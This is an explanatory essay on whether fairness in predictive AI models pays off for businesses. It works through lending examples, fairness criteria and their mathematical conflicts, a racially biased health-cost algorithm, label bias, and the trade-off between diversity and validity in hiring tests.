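# Does unfairness make AI models worse and less profitable? The business case for equitable AI

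## The business case for fair AI and the claims it rests on

The business case for fair AI is the argument that a company should make its AI models treat groups of people more equally because doing so raises profit or lowers risk. These models mostly score loan applicants, rank job candidates, pick out patients for extra care or set prices. A fairness failure occurs when a model's errors, decisions or benefits differ between groups, such as men and women, in a way that someone has reason to object to. Many people object on moral grounds, and the business case is meant for managers whom those objections have not persuaded.

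In *Bias is eating your AI budget*, Alicia Skubick, chief communications officer at the review site Trustpilot, calls bias "a cost center hiding in plain sight". She likens it to technical debt, the engineers' term for software shortcuts that have to be fixed later. She argues that a firm that rushes a biased system into service loses customers, then pays to retrain the model, deal with legal problems and win back trust. Firms that build fairness in from the start, she writes, "will scale faster, comply faster and spend dramatically less on clean-up". Some of her evidence concerns clumsy automation in general, such as the reviewer who got stuck trying to close an account after a death in the family. Her figure for British online sales at risk also covers bad experiences with AI of every kind, not just those caused by bias.

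### Five claims

Skubick does not set out her premises one by one. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. A disparity between groups is a sign of a defect in the model.
2. The defect makes the model perform worse on new people, meaning people absent from the data it was built on.
3. The firm bears the resulting loss.
4. The loss is larger than the cost of repair.
5. So fairness pays.

Claims 1 and 2 are about statistics, while claims 3 and 4 are about money. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022), a review for business scholars, describes a bank that systematically underestimates how likely women are to repay a loan. The bank's model is defective because its estimates are wrong. The bank repeats the mistake with the next woman who applies, and it loses the profit on every good loan it refuses. Claims 1 to 3 therefore hold in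 this example, but claim 4 remains open because the example doesn't include the cost of fixing the model.

In other cases, the argument fails at claim 1. The American retailer Staples once adjusted its online prices based on how close a customer lived to a competitor's store. Low-income customers often lived farther away, so they paid more. De-Arteaga and colleagues class this as an injustice that does not come from inaccuracy, because the disparity would remain a problem even if the retailer had correctly estimated what each customer would pay. A critic can call the pricing unfair, but that unfairness gives the retailer no reason to think its model is faulty.

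For claim 4, Skubick cites an estimate that fixing a system after rollout can cost tens to hundreds of millions, and argues that firms should therefore act early. But that cost also gives firms whose models are already running a reason not to fix them.

### From past records to a decision

To judge claims 1 and 2, readers need to know what a predictive model does, and lending is the simplest example. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) describes the standard procedure. A lender starts with records of past borrowers. Each record contains features x, such as income and debt ratio, and an outcome y, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not.

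Training is a search for a function h that turns the features into a number between 0 and 1 and comes as close as possible, on average, to the actual outcomes. Closeness is measured by a "loss function", a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the outcome. To score a new applicant, the lender feeds the applicant's features, x, into h and gets an estimated probability of repayment. The lender approves the loan if h(x) is at least a threshold, τ, and refuses it otherwise.

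The threshold is a business choice. If a lender earns g on a repaid loan and loses l on a default, a loan to someone who repays with probability p makes money on average when pg > (1 − p)l, which rearranges to p > l / (g + l). A lender that earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $3,000 on a default therefore breaks even at a repayment probability of 3,000 / 4,000, or 0.75.

Group differences can enter a model at several points. Training minimises the average penalty over everyone, so errors on a small group have little effect on it. The records also depend on earlier decisions, because a lender finds out whether someone repays only after lending to them. Deleting the column for sex or race is not enough to prevent these differences. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that salary can stand in for gender where men earn more, and that a postcode can stand in for race.

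### Three meanings of "fair"

In this example, 200 loan applicants are split evenly between two groups, and a model gives each applicant a score of either 0.8 or 0.2. The lender's threshold is 0.75. The table also includes who would have repaid if everyone had received a loan, which no real lender knows in full.

| Group | Score | Applicants | Would repay | Would default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
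| A | 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 10 | Approve |
| A | 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 40 | Refuse |
| B | 0.8 | 25 | 20 | 5 | Approve |
| B | 0.2 | 75 | 15 | 60 | Refuse |

*Equal selection rates*, also called statistical parity, means the lender approves the same share of each group. Here it approves 50% of group A and 25% of group B, so the model doesn't meet this criterion.

*Equal error rates*, or equalised odds, means that the lender makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both groups. Among people who would repay, it wrongly refuses 10 of 50 in group A (20%) and 15 of 35 in group B (43%). Among people who would default, it wrongly approves 10 of 50 in group A (20%) and 5 of 65 in group B (8%). The model fails this test too, and both gaps disadvantage group B.

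*Calibration* means that a score has the same meaning in every group. The model is calibrated because, in both group A and group B, 80% of people with a score of 0.8 would repay and 20% of people with a score of 0.2 would.

The lender cannot satisfy all three by adjusting its decisions, because 50% of group A would repay but only 35% of group B would. To equalise approval rates, the lender has to accept 25 of the low scorers in group B, of whom five repay. Now half of the approved people in group B repay, compared with 80% in group A, so approval no longer implies the same chance of repayment in both groups. To bring wrongful refusals in group B down to 20%, the lender has to accept 40 low scorers, and then it approves 37 of the 65 people in that group who would default (57%). With these scores, the lender can match both error rates only by turning away some of the high scorers in group A,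 unless it lends to everyone.

De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise mathematical results showing that the three criteria are mutually exclusive when base rates differ. The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, an American tool for predicting which defendants will reoffend. Critics objected, correctly, that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future offenders more often than white ones. The developer replied, also correctly, that a given score meant the same thing for both groups.

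Claim 1 is therefore indefinite until someone specifies which disparity indicates a defect, and people choose different ones. In *How fair AI can make us richer*, Sandra Wachter, who works on law and technology at Oxford, argues that tests of equal error rates assume existing records are accurate and neutral, which they often are not. For important decisions about people in Europe, Wachter prefers tests that compare decision rates, because they fit the aim of European non-discrimination law. De-Arteaga and colleagues would choose the measure based on how the score is used. Calibration matters a good deal if a human expert reads the score as a probability, but the rate of false alarms may matter more if the decision imposes a burden, such as denying bail.

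Companies can misuse this freedom. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) warns of "ethics-shopping", in which a company promotes whichever interpretation of fairness suits its existing goals. For example, if the lender in the table wanted to change nothing, it could announce that its scores are calibrated.

### Buyer, user and subject

Claim 3 is that the firm bears the loss. Whether it does depends on whom the model fails, and the people around a model often have separate interests. When an employer buys software to rank job applications, for example, the employer is the buyer, the recruiter who works down the ranking is the user, and the applicant being ranked is the subject. The vendor is the company that built the software and sells it to many employers. Workday is one such vendor. *AI bias isn't just an error in the algorithm* (Bano and Zowghi, 2026) describes the lawsuit in which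 the company denies that its screening tools discriminated by age, disability and race.

Suppose hiring software ranks capable applicants over fifty too low, and one of them misses out on a job. The employer loses the difference in performance between that applicant and the person it hired, which may be small if many people applied. It will also struggle to notice the loss, because it never sees how the rejected applicant would have worked. The recruiter saves the same number of hours either way. The vendor loses nothing unless the employer discovers the problem and switches vendors because of it.

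Suppose a dictation program fails to understand a customer who bought it for her own use. She notices within minutes and can ask for her money back. A loan applicant is an intermediate case. She is the subject of the bank's model but also a possible customer, so the bank loses the profit on her loan if it wrongly refuses her.

Interviews with people who build AI suggest that pressure to work on fairness comes from customers. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), an interview study, found that some teams working to a client's deadlines and performance targets dealt with fairness only if the client explicitly required it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of practitioners. In several of them, teams put more into responsible AI, the industry's term for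 work on fairness, transparency and safety, once the companies deploying a system or the people using it showed concrete interest, though neither group includes the applicants a system rejects.

The buyer can even gain from the subject's loss. An article in Design Observer (2025) argues that firms with biased AI "forfeit innovation, market share, and growth", and reports that biased mortgage algorithms cost non-white borrowers $765 million a year in excess interest between 2008 and 2015. But borrowers pay that interest to lenders. Unless those borrowers defaulted or found a cheaper lender, the figure measures a transfer to the lending side, and it supports a moral complaint better than it supports claim 3.

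### The route through lawsuits and reputation

A loss to the subject can still harm the firm through lawsuits, regulatory action or press coverage. This is a second argument for the same conclusion, and many companies lead with it. *What is AI bias*, from the software company Salesforce, puts reputational risk first among its business reasons for fixing bias, and mentions public backlash, regulatory scrutiny and media scandals.

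The second argument does not need claims 1 and 2, because even a perfectly accurate model can cause a scandal if people object to how the firm uses it. It requires instead that somebody detect the disparity and be able to prove or publicise it. If q is the chance of this happening, L the damage when it does, and C the cost of repair, the firm gains from repair when qL is greater than C.

Unfairness by an algorithm is hard to detect. A worker may well notice that her employer promoted a colleague over her, but Wachter observes that people have nothing to compare their treatment with when an algorithm never shows them a job advertisement or shows them a higher price. The two arguments therefore have different implications for hidden unfairness. If the first is right, a disparity that nobody notices still loses the firm money, whereas under the second it costs the firm nothing until somebody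 finds it.

### Who makes the argument, and who doubts it

Companies that sell AI, or services meant to make it trustworthy, often argue that fair AI is good for business. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *The AI ethics trust engine* uses a survey of 915 executives to link spending on AI ethics in general with higher profit from AI, although 62% of organisations in the same research reported regular tension between business goals and ethical values. Scholars also make the business case, with more qualifications. De-Arteaga and colleagues call the common assumption of a trade-off between fairness and business goals "often mistaken or short-sighted", but also list the circumstances in which the trade-off is real.

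Employees at technology companies make the business case for fair AI because they need a budget. Deng and colleagues report that many practitioners appeal to long-term profit, customer trust and the risk of regulation when they ask their leaders for support. They have to persuade their leaders because companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development, a problem mentioned in more than 120 of the 161 studies. Several of the studies also warn that relying too heavily on the profit argument can turn the work into branding, with fairness tools that serve public relations and leave the harm in place.

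Wachter concedes that sexism, racism and ableism do not appear to hurt the big technology firms much financially, but she maintains that fairer AI would make firms richer, because biased grades, references and salary records hide talented people and reliable borrowers. However, *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (2018) argues that companies whose systems optimise for the companies' own benefit may lack the incentive to apply fairness methods at all.

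Some practitioners describe that incentive. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen professionals in Ireland and the UK, six of whom reported a conflict between fairness and profitability. One senior data analyst said that in sectors such as finance and insurance, analysts prepare several options for a model, usually with different features, and senior leaders choose among them based on financial targets and projections. If fairer models were more profitable in those firms, and the projections captured the gain, the leaders would already be choosing them. Defenders of the business case can answer that the projections omit some effects of unfairness. De-Arteaga and colleagues name some candidates: damage to reputation, less diverse teams, and people who stop investing in themselves because an unfair model gives them no reason to.

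## Whether unequal results show that a model is invalid

Claim 1, that a disparity is a sign of a defect, is older than AI. In the 1960s, critics of school and employment tests argued that the tests must be faulty because Black Americans scored lower on average than white Americans. Psychologists replied that a gap in scores could not show whether a test was faulty, because accurate and faulty tests can both produce one. The methods they developed for telling the two apart also work for predictive models.

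Their central term is validity, the degree to which a score supports the use somebody makes of it. An eyesight test, for example, may be a valid way to screen pilots but is a poor way to choose accountants.

A score has *construct validity* if it measures what its users want it to measure. Psychologists use "construct" to mean a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or the need for medical care. Researchers check construct validity by comparing the score with other signs of the same quality. If a score measures the need for care, for example, people with high scores should also tend to have worse blood test results.

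*Predictive validity* is how well a score forecasts a later outcome. Researchers usually report it as a correlation, r, which is 0 if the score carries no information about the outcome and 1 if the two rise together in a straight line. With an r of 0.5, people who score one standard deviation above the mean will, on average, be half a standard deviation above the mean on the outcome.

A model can have high predictive validity and low construct validity. Developers can only train a model on recorded outcomes, so they often use a proxy target, a measurable outcome that replaces the one that matters. The model may then predict the proxy very well but still be a poor predictor of the outcome that matters.

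### Cleary's test

In 1968 the psychologist T. Anne Cleary proposed a definition of test bias that psychologists still use. It compares people from different groups who have the same score, and asks whether they go on to do equally well. In modern notation, the researcher fits this equation:

Y = a + bX + cG + dXG + e

Here Y is the outcome, X is the score, G is 1 for members of the group under study and 0 for everyone else, and e is the part of the outcome that the other terms don't explain. If c and d are both zero, a single line relates scores to outcomes in both groups, and the test is unbiased in Cleary's sense. If c is not zero, one group's line lies above the other's, and if d is not zero, the lines have different slopes. In either case, a single line fitted to everyone will consistently under-predict or over-predict for one group. Psychologists call this differential prediction.

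Suppose an employer hires 100 men and 100 women with the same spread of scores on an entrance test, and later measures their output. Men with a score of X produce 10 + 0.8X on average and women produce 14 + 0.8X, so c is 4 and d is 0. If the employer ignores sex, it will fit the line 12 + 0.8X, which under-predicts women's output by 2 and over-predicts men's by 2. If it hires everyone who scores at least 50, it turns away a woman with a score of 49, whose expected output is 53.2, and accepts a man with a score of 50, whose expected output is 50. The employer would miss this error if it looked only at the correlation within each sex, because moving a whole line up or down leaves that correlation unchanged.

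A model can also pass the test when its average scores differ between groups. Suppose men averaged 60 and women 50, and output followed the line 10 + 0.8X for both groups, where X is the score. Men would then average 58 in output and women 50. The employer would hire more men, but the difference in scores would reflect a difference in output.

Cleary applied the method to admissions tests and grades at three American colleges with both Black and white students. At two colleges, the two groups' regression lines did not differ significantly. At the third, a common line predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, the opposite of what the critics expected.

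By contrast, *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) describes a health-risk model that ignored race and under-predicted Black participants' risk. One suspected reason was that Black participants' records were more often missing family history of disease, which helps predict risk. Adding race improved the model's calibration and raised Black participants' share of the half with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%.

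Cleary's test relies on Y being accurate. Suppose the employer has no measure of output and uses supervisors' ratings instead, and the supervisors rate women four points too low. The women's line drops from 14 + 0.8X to 10 + 0.8X, which is the same as the men's line. The entrance test now passes Cleary's test, even though it still understates what women will produce.

### The care-management algorithm

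The best-known study of bias in a medical algorithm, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), found the same problem in a real product. American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers examined one of these tools, with access to its inputs, target and scores, and to the patients' later health.

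The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

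The researchers then compared Black and white patients with similar scores.

| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Medical costs that year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Medical costs that year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

Patients in the two groups with the same score had nearly the same costs but different levels of illness. Laboratory results agreed with the count of conditions. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and more anaemia.

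The two results are compatible because health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues could not isolate the reason, but they suggest several possibilities, including transport, competing demands from jobs and child care, distrust of the health system, and doctors' behaviour. Whatever the cause, they write, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

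To estimate how many Black patients the programme was missing, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally sick. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital could not achieve this with a prediction alone, because the simulation uses how sick each patient actually was that year, which nobody knows in advance.

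In a more practical experiment, the researchers changed what the models were trained to predict. They trained three new models on the same inputs, again without race, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target of the model | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
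| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

*The middle columns give the share of the whole population's costs or conditions that the top 3% account for.*

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients and made the model better at finding illness but worse at predicting cost. The original algorithm was therefore valid for an insurer setting next year's budget but invalid for a hospital looking for its sickest patients.

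These programmes are partly meant to save money by preventing emergencies, and avoidable cost is a better target for that purpose than total cost. In the table, the model trained on avoidable cost picked out a group responsible for 21.5% of avoidable spending, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total cost, and its group included about 50% more Black patients. For a buyer who wanted to prevent emergencies, the racial disparity was a sign that the total-cost model was performing badly. It is less clear how much money the buyer would have saved by switching models, since patients with high avoidable costs are not necessarily the ones whose costs the programme can reduce.

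Doctors made the final decision for many patients and could have corrected the score, but they corrected very little of it. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of the score. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

### What happened to these algorithms

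The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which confirmed them by repeating the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At equal scores, the Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The company and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the study appeared, they were still planning to make such a change to the product.

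Within days, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group about Impact Pro, which they understood to be the product in the study. Their October 2019 letter, reported by the trade magazine Government Technology, told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or to stop using it.

Federal rules introduced in 2024 require health organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The 2019 algorithm left out race but used age and sex, so this duty would cover it. Organisations would not have to identify a tool that used none of the listed inputs, however badly its target measured illness. A federal court struck out parts of the wider 2024 rule in October 2025.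 In June 2026, the US health department (HHS) announced that the court's order affected only provisions on gender identity and that the department would keep enforcing the protections against racial discrimination.

Most American hospitals now use predictive models, and many check at least some of them for bias. But in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) argues that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are building ways to detect inequity, even as federal requirements narrow. Runquist wants hospital leaders to demand more transparency from vendors, since buyers have the most direct influence over what these tools do.

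### A perfect predictor with unequal results

In the care-management case, the disparity pointed to a real fault, but a model can produce a large disparity without making any mistakes.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans, and 80 people in group A and 60 in group B would repay. A lender with a perfect model would approve exactly those 140 people, yet its approval rates would be 80% for group A and 60% for group B, a ratio of 0.75.

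That ratio is below the American four-fifths guideline. Under this guideline, which comes from 1978 federal rules on hiring, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is evidence of adverse impact. People often apply it to other decisions, including loans. A procedure that falls below the ratio is not automatically invalid, but the employer generally has to show that it is valid for the job. A lender with a perfect model could easily do the equivalent.

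The lender can reach a ratio of 0.8 only by making errors. It could approve four people in group B who will default, or refuse five people in group A who would repay.

Group B may repay less often because of past injustice, such as lower pay for the same work. That may be a good reason to change the lender's policy or the wider economy, but it does not show that the lender's predictions are wrong. The example settles claim 1, because if a model with no errors can produce a disparity, unequal selection rates alone cannot prove that a model has a defect.

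### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Two mathematical results show that, in most cases, a valid but imperfect model can't make mistakes equally often in each group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan published one in 2016, and Chouldechova published the other in 2017. A perfect predictor is an exception because it makes no mistakes. These results matter for claim 1 because a supporter might compare error rates instead of selection rates, and expect them to be equal if the model is valid.

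The proof of the first is short. Let p be the base rate, here the share of a group that would repay. Let x be the average score of the people who would repay and y the average score of the people who would default. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in the group must equal its base rate:

px + (1 − p)y = p

This rearranges to y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p). If the lender also wants repayers to get the same average score in both groups, and defaulters too, then x and y are the same in both groups, so p must be the same. If the base rates differ, the lender cannot have all three properties unless the model is perfect. In that case x is 1 and y is 0, so the left side is 0 / 0, which is undefined.

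The 200 loan applicants in the previous section illustrate this. Their scores were calibrated, and the base rates of repayment were 50% in group A and 35% in group B. Repayers had an average score of 0.68 in group A and 0.54 in group B, and defaulters averaged 0.32 and 0.25.

Chouldechova's version concerns yes-or-no decisions. Let v be the share of approved applicants who repay, m the share of repayers whom the lender wrongly refuses, and f the share of defaulters whom it wrongly approves. Then in any group:

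f = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

Suppose the lender achieves v = 80% and m = 20% in both groups. If the base rate is 50% in group A and 35% in group B, it must approve 20% of the defaulters in group A and 11% of those in group B. That gap follows from the arithmetic, not from bias in the data or the programming, and the lender can remove it only by letting v or m differ between the groups.

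An imperfect but calibrated model will therefore normally produce unequal error rates when base rates differ. Conversely, if an imperfect model has equal error rates of this kind across groups with different base rates, the same score probably means different things in each group, and a bank that reads the scores as probabilities will misjudge some people.

Calibration is still not a sufficient test of validity. A lender could give every applicant in group B a score of 0.35. The scores would be calibrated, because 35% of the group would repay, but the lender would refuse all of them, including the 35 good customers. Psychologists call it differential validity when a score sorts people less well within one group than another. An auditor has to check for this separately, because comparing average outcomes at equal scores can fail to reveal it.

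### Gaps that come from chance

Some measured disparities are too uncertain to show that a model is invalid. In the loan example, the lender wrongly refused 20% of the repayers in group A and 43% of those in group B, but there were only 50 repayers in group A and 35 in group B. If the applicants were a random sample from a larger population, the gap of 23 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 20 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 43 points.

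A model's predictions also depend on which records its developer trained it on. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 versions of a simple model to predict reoffending, each on a different random sample of the same COMPAS records. All 100 versions agreed about one defendant but split evenly about another, so the second defendant's prediction would depend on which version the developer kept.

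They measured this with "self-consistency", the probability that two versions of a model agree about a person. If B₀ of B versions predict no and B₁ predict yes, the estimate is

1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

If every version of the model makes the same prediction for a person, the score is 1. If 101 versions split 51 to 50, the score is about 0.5, the same as the chance that two coin tosses match. With random forests, a more flexible type of model, nearly a quarter of the people in the COMPAS data had scores close to 0.5.

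Error rates for each group also varied widely between single versions. A researcher who trained only a few versions could find a serious disparity that another researcher, using other random samples, would not. To get a more stable answer, Cooper and colleagues combined many versions by majority vote and had the combined model decline to predict when self-consistency was below 0.75. On the COMPAS records, the gap in false alarms between white and non-white defendants was then between 1.8 and 3 percentage points. Results were also close to equal on almost every other dataset they tried, including mortgage records from New York and Texas with more than 800,000 entries in total. One of the two exceptions was an older dataset for predicting people's incomes, where the rate of one type of error differed between men and women by 4.1 to 5.8 points.

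This is a strong warning about research based on a handful of models, but it does not eliminate the disparities in products already in use. One version of the method would leave almost half of the COMPAS cases undecided, and a person or another system would still have to decide them. The experiments also used new models trained on COMPAS records, whereas the public dispute concerned the commercial COMPAS score. A company that deploys a single model applies it to everybody, and the model's mistakes affect people even if a retrained version would not have repeated them.

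If the decision on a quarter of applicants depends on which random sample the developer drew, the firm is making those decisions more or less by lottery. This instability is a fault that affects everybody, and it gives the firm reason to improve the model even if every group is treated alike.

### When the recorded outcome is biased

Chance cannot explain the care-management result, because the gap appeared in about 100,000 yearly patient records at one hospital and again among 3.7 million patients nationally. A hundred versions of the model, all trained on cost, could make identical predictions for each patient and still all understate the needs of Black patients. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be perfectly self-consistent and still wrong, since their measure of self-consistency ignores the recorded outcome.

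The same problem weakens the perfect-predictor example in practice. A model can only be perfect at predicting what was recorded, and the record may be biased. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) use arrests as their example in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the data only show who was arrested, and police arrest more people in the places they patrol more heavily. A perfect predictor of arrest would therefore overstate the risk posed by people in those places.

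They also show that adding information can make such a model worse. Two people might have the same number of past arrests, though one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood and the other in a lightly policed one. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, the person from the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer crimes, since it takes fewer crimes there to build up the same record. That person is less likely to offend in future but more likely to be arrested, so a model that includes neighbourhood will predict arrests better and crime worse. In general, leaving out a feature improves the model if, among people who are alike on the other features, that feature is positively related to the proxy and negatively related to the real outcome, or the reverse.

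Nobody can confirm that these conditions hold for crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had records of 25,918 felony arrests but none of undetected crime, so they simulated it. The relationship they assumed determined whether including neighbourhood helped or hurt the model. They could check the conditions for health care, because the synthetic data released by Obermeyer and colleagues include both cost and illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, one using 150 features and the other using only the 128 that described the patient's current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model identified more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases and selected more Black patients.

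The possibility that a record might be biased proves nothing about a particular model. The care-management study was persuasive because it had a second measure of the outcome, from diagnoses and laboratory tests. This kind of check does not need a large sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method for comparing possible targets and applies it to the same health-cost problem with a racially balanced sample of only 1,024 records.

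### A rule for reading disparities

A disparity indicates that a model is invalid for a particular use if people with the same score have different outcomes depending on their group. The outcome has to be the one the user cares about, and the difference has to be larger than chance would produce. An auditor can apply this in four steps:

1. Write down what the model is for, and find a measure of that outcome which does not share the faults of the model's target. A hospital looking for sick patients needs medical measurements as well as bills.
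2. Compare the groups' outcomes at equal scores, with a margin of error, and repeat the comparison on retrained versions of the model if the developer can supply them. A difference that persists is evidence of invalidity.
3. Check whether the score separates good outcomes from bad ones about as well within each group. If it does so much less well in one group, it is a poor guide to the people in that group, even if it is right about them on average.
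4. If the model passes these checks, do not count unequal selection rates or error rates as further evidence against it. People may still have moral or legal reasons to object to them.

If no independent measure exists for the first step, as with undetected crime, the auditor cannot say whether the model is valid. The auditor can only draw a conclusion that depends on a stated assumption about the missing outcome.

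Averages over a whole group can also hide where a model is wrong. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted the cost-based score in the synthetic care-management data into a prediction of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions per patient, almost equal to the true average of 1.36. But the score under-predicted by 0.78 conditions for the sickest third of the records and over-predicted for everyone else. It also understated Black patients' illness by 0.65 conditions more than white patients'. Part of this gap arose because 49% of the Black patients' records were in the sickest third, compared with 33% of the white patients', and the score was too low there for both races. The rest was a difference in error between Black and white patients who were otherwise similar. A developer could shrink the first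 part by correcting the score for very sick patients of any race, but would need to examine the target or the missing features to address the second.

The lender with 200 applicants passes these checks, though a sample this small leaves room for doubt. People with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups, and the score separates repayers from defaulters about equally well in each. Its approval rates of 50% and 25% therefore don't show that the model is invalid. A perfect model would approve 50% and 35%, so differing base rates explain 15 points of the 25-point gap. The other 10 points exist because the lender's model is too imprecise to identify more of the good borrowers in group B.

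## Whether removing group differences makes a model less valid

The business case assumes that a firm can make its model both fairer and better. Personnel psychologists, who study how employers choose staff, have long argued that these aims conflict. The tests that seemed to predict job performance best also produced some of the largest gaps between racial groups, so employers apparently had to give up some accuracy to hire a more diverse workforce. Psychologists call this trade-off the diversity-validity dilemma. If it is real, a manager who reduces the group differences in a model's scores should expect the model to become less accurate.

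### The diversity-validity dilemma

General mental ability tests, which ask applicants to reason with words, numbers and patterns, are central to the dispute. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised 85 years of research and estimated the correlation between these tests and job performance at 0.51, among the highest for any method. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31.

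| Selection method | Validity, Schmidt and Hunter | Validity, Sackett and colleagues | Black–white gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.2 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Biodata (scored questions about life history) | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.3 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.7 |
| Mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.8 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.1 |
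| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.19 | about 0 |

*Gaps are approximate averages from American research, in standard deviations, with white applicants scoring higher.*

The gaps have large effects on hiring. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and an employer sets its cutoff to accept the top 10% of white applicants. With a gap of 0.8 standard deviations, it accepts 1.9% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.19. With a gap of 0.2, it accepts 6.9%, a ratio of 0.69, which still fails the four-fifths guideline. If the employer accepts the top half of white applicants, the same two gaps give ratios of 0.42 and 0.84.

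Most of that disparity need not reflect a difference in performance. If a mental ability test has a validity of 0.31 and is unbiased in Cleary's sense, a gap of 0.8 in scores predicts a gap of only about 0.25 in performance (0.31 × 0.8). An employer that could rank applicants by their future performance would accept 6.3% of Black applicants, compared with 1.9% for an employer that uses the test. More than half of the difference in hiring rates therefore comes from the test's weakness as a predictor.

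Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimates because they thought earlier researchers had overcorrected for a statistical problem. Employers can only measure the performance of people they hired. If they hired on test scores, those people's scores vary less than applicants' scores do, which makes the correlation between scores and performance too low. Researchers therefore scale it up. For example, a correlation of 0.25 among staff becomes 0.36 if applicants' scores are one and a half times as spread out. But many studies tested existing staff whom the employer had chosen in some other way, so their scores varied almost as much as applicants' scores. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had applied large corrections to these studies too.

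*Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) combined updated estimates for six selection methods: biodata, mental ability tests, conscientiousness tests, structured interviews, integrity tests and situational judgment tests, which ask what an applicant would do in a described situation. Leaving out mental ability tests substantially reduced adverse impact and generally had little or no effect on the combination's validity. A test improves a combined score only if it adds information the other methods miss, and mental ability tests added little.

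An employer would still have to sacrifice some validity to reach a ratio of 0.80, though less than psychologists used to think. This result depends on having good substitutes. An employer that uses only a mental ability test and drops it without replacing it loses all the information the test gave.

### Adjusting the scores

A developer can also keep every test and change how the model combines them. Fairness-aware algorithms do this during training by penalising a model when its selection rates differ too much between groups. In *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that this kind of adjustment must create differential prediction, where the same score predicts different average outcomes for different groups.

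The simplest version of their argument concerns averages. Suppose white employees average 60 in output and Black employees average 55, and an algorithm adjusts the scores until both groups average 50. A regression line always passes through the average score and average outcome of the people it is fitted to, so the white employees' line predicts an output of 60 at a score of 50, and the Black employees' line predicts 55. A single line can't pass through both points. If the groups are equally large, a common line predicts 57.5 at that score, which is too high for Black employees and too low for white employees.

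Their theorem covers adjustments that only narrow the gap. For an employer that wants the best performance it can get at a given ratio of selection rates, the ideal score is

f(x) = E(Y | x) + λ × Pr(G = 1 | x)

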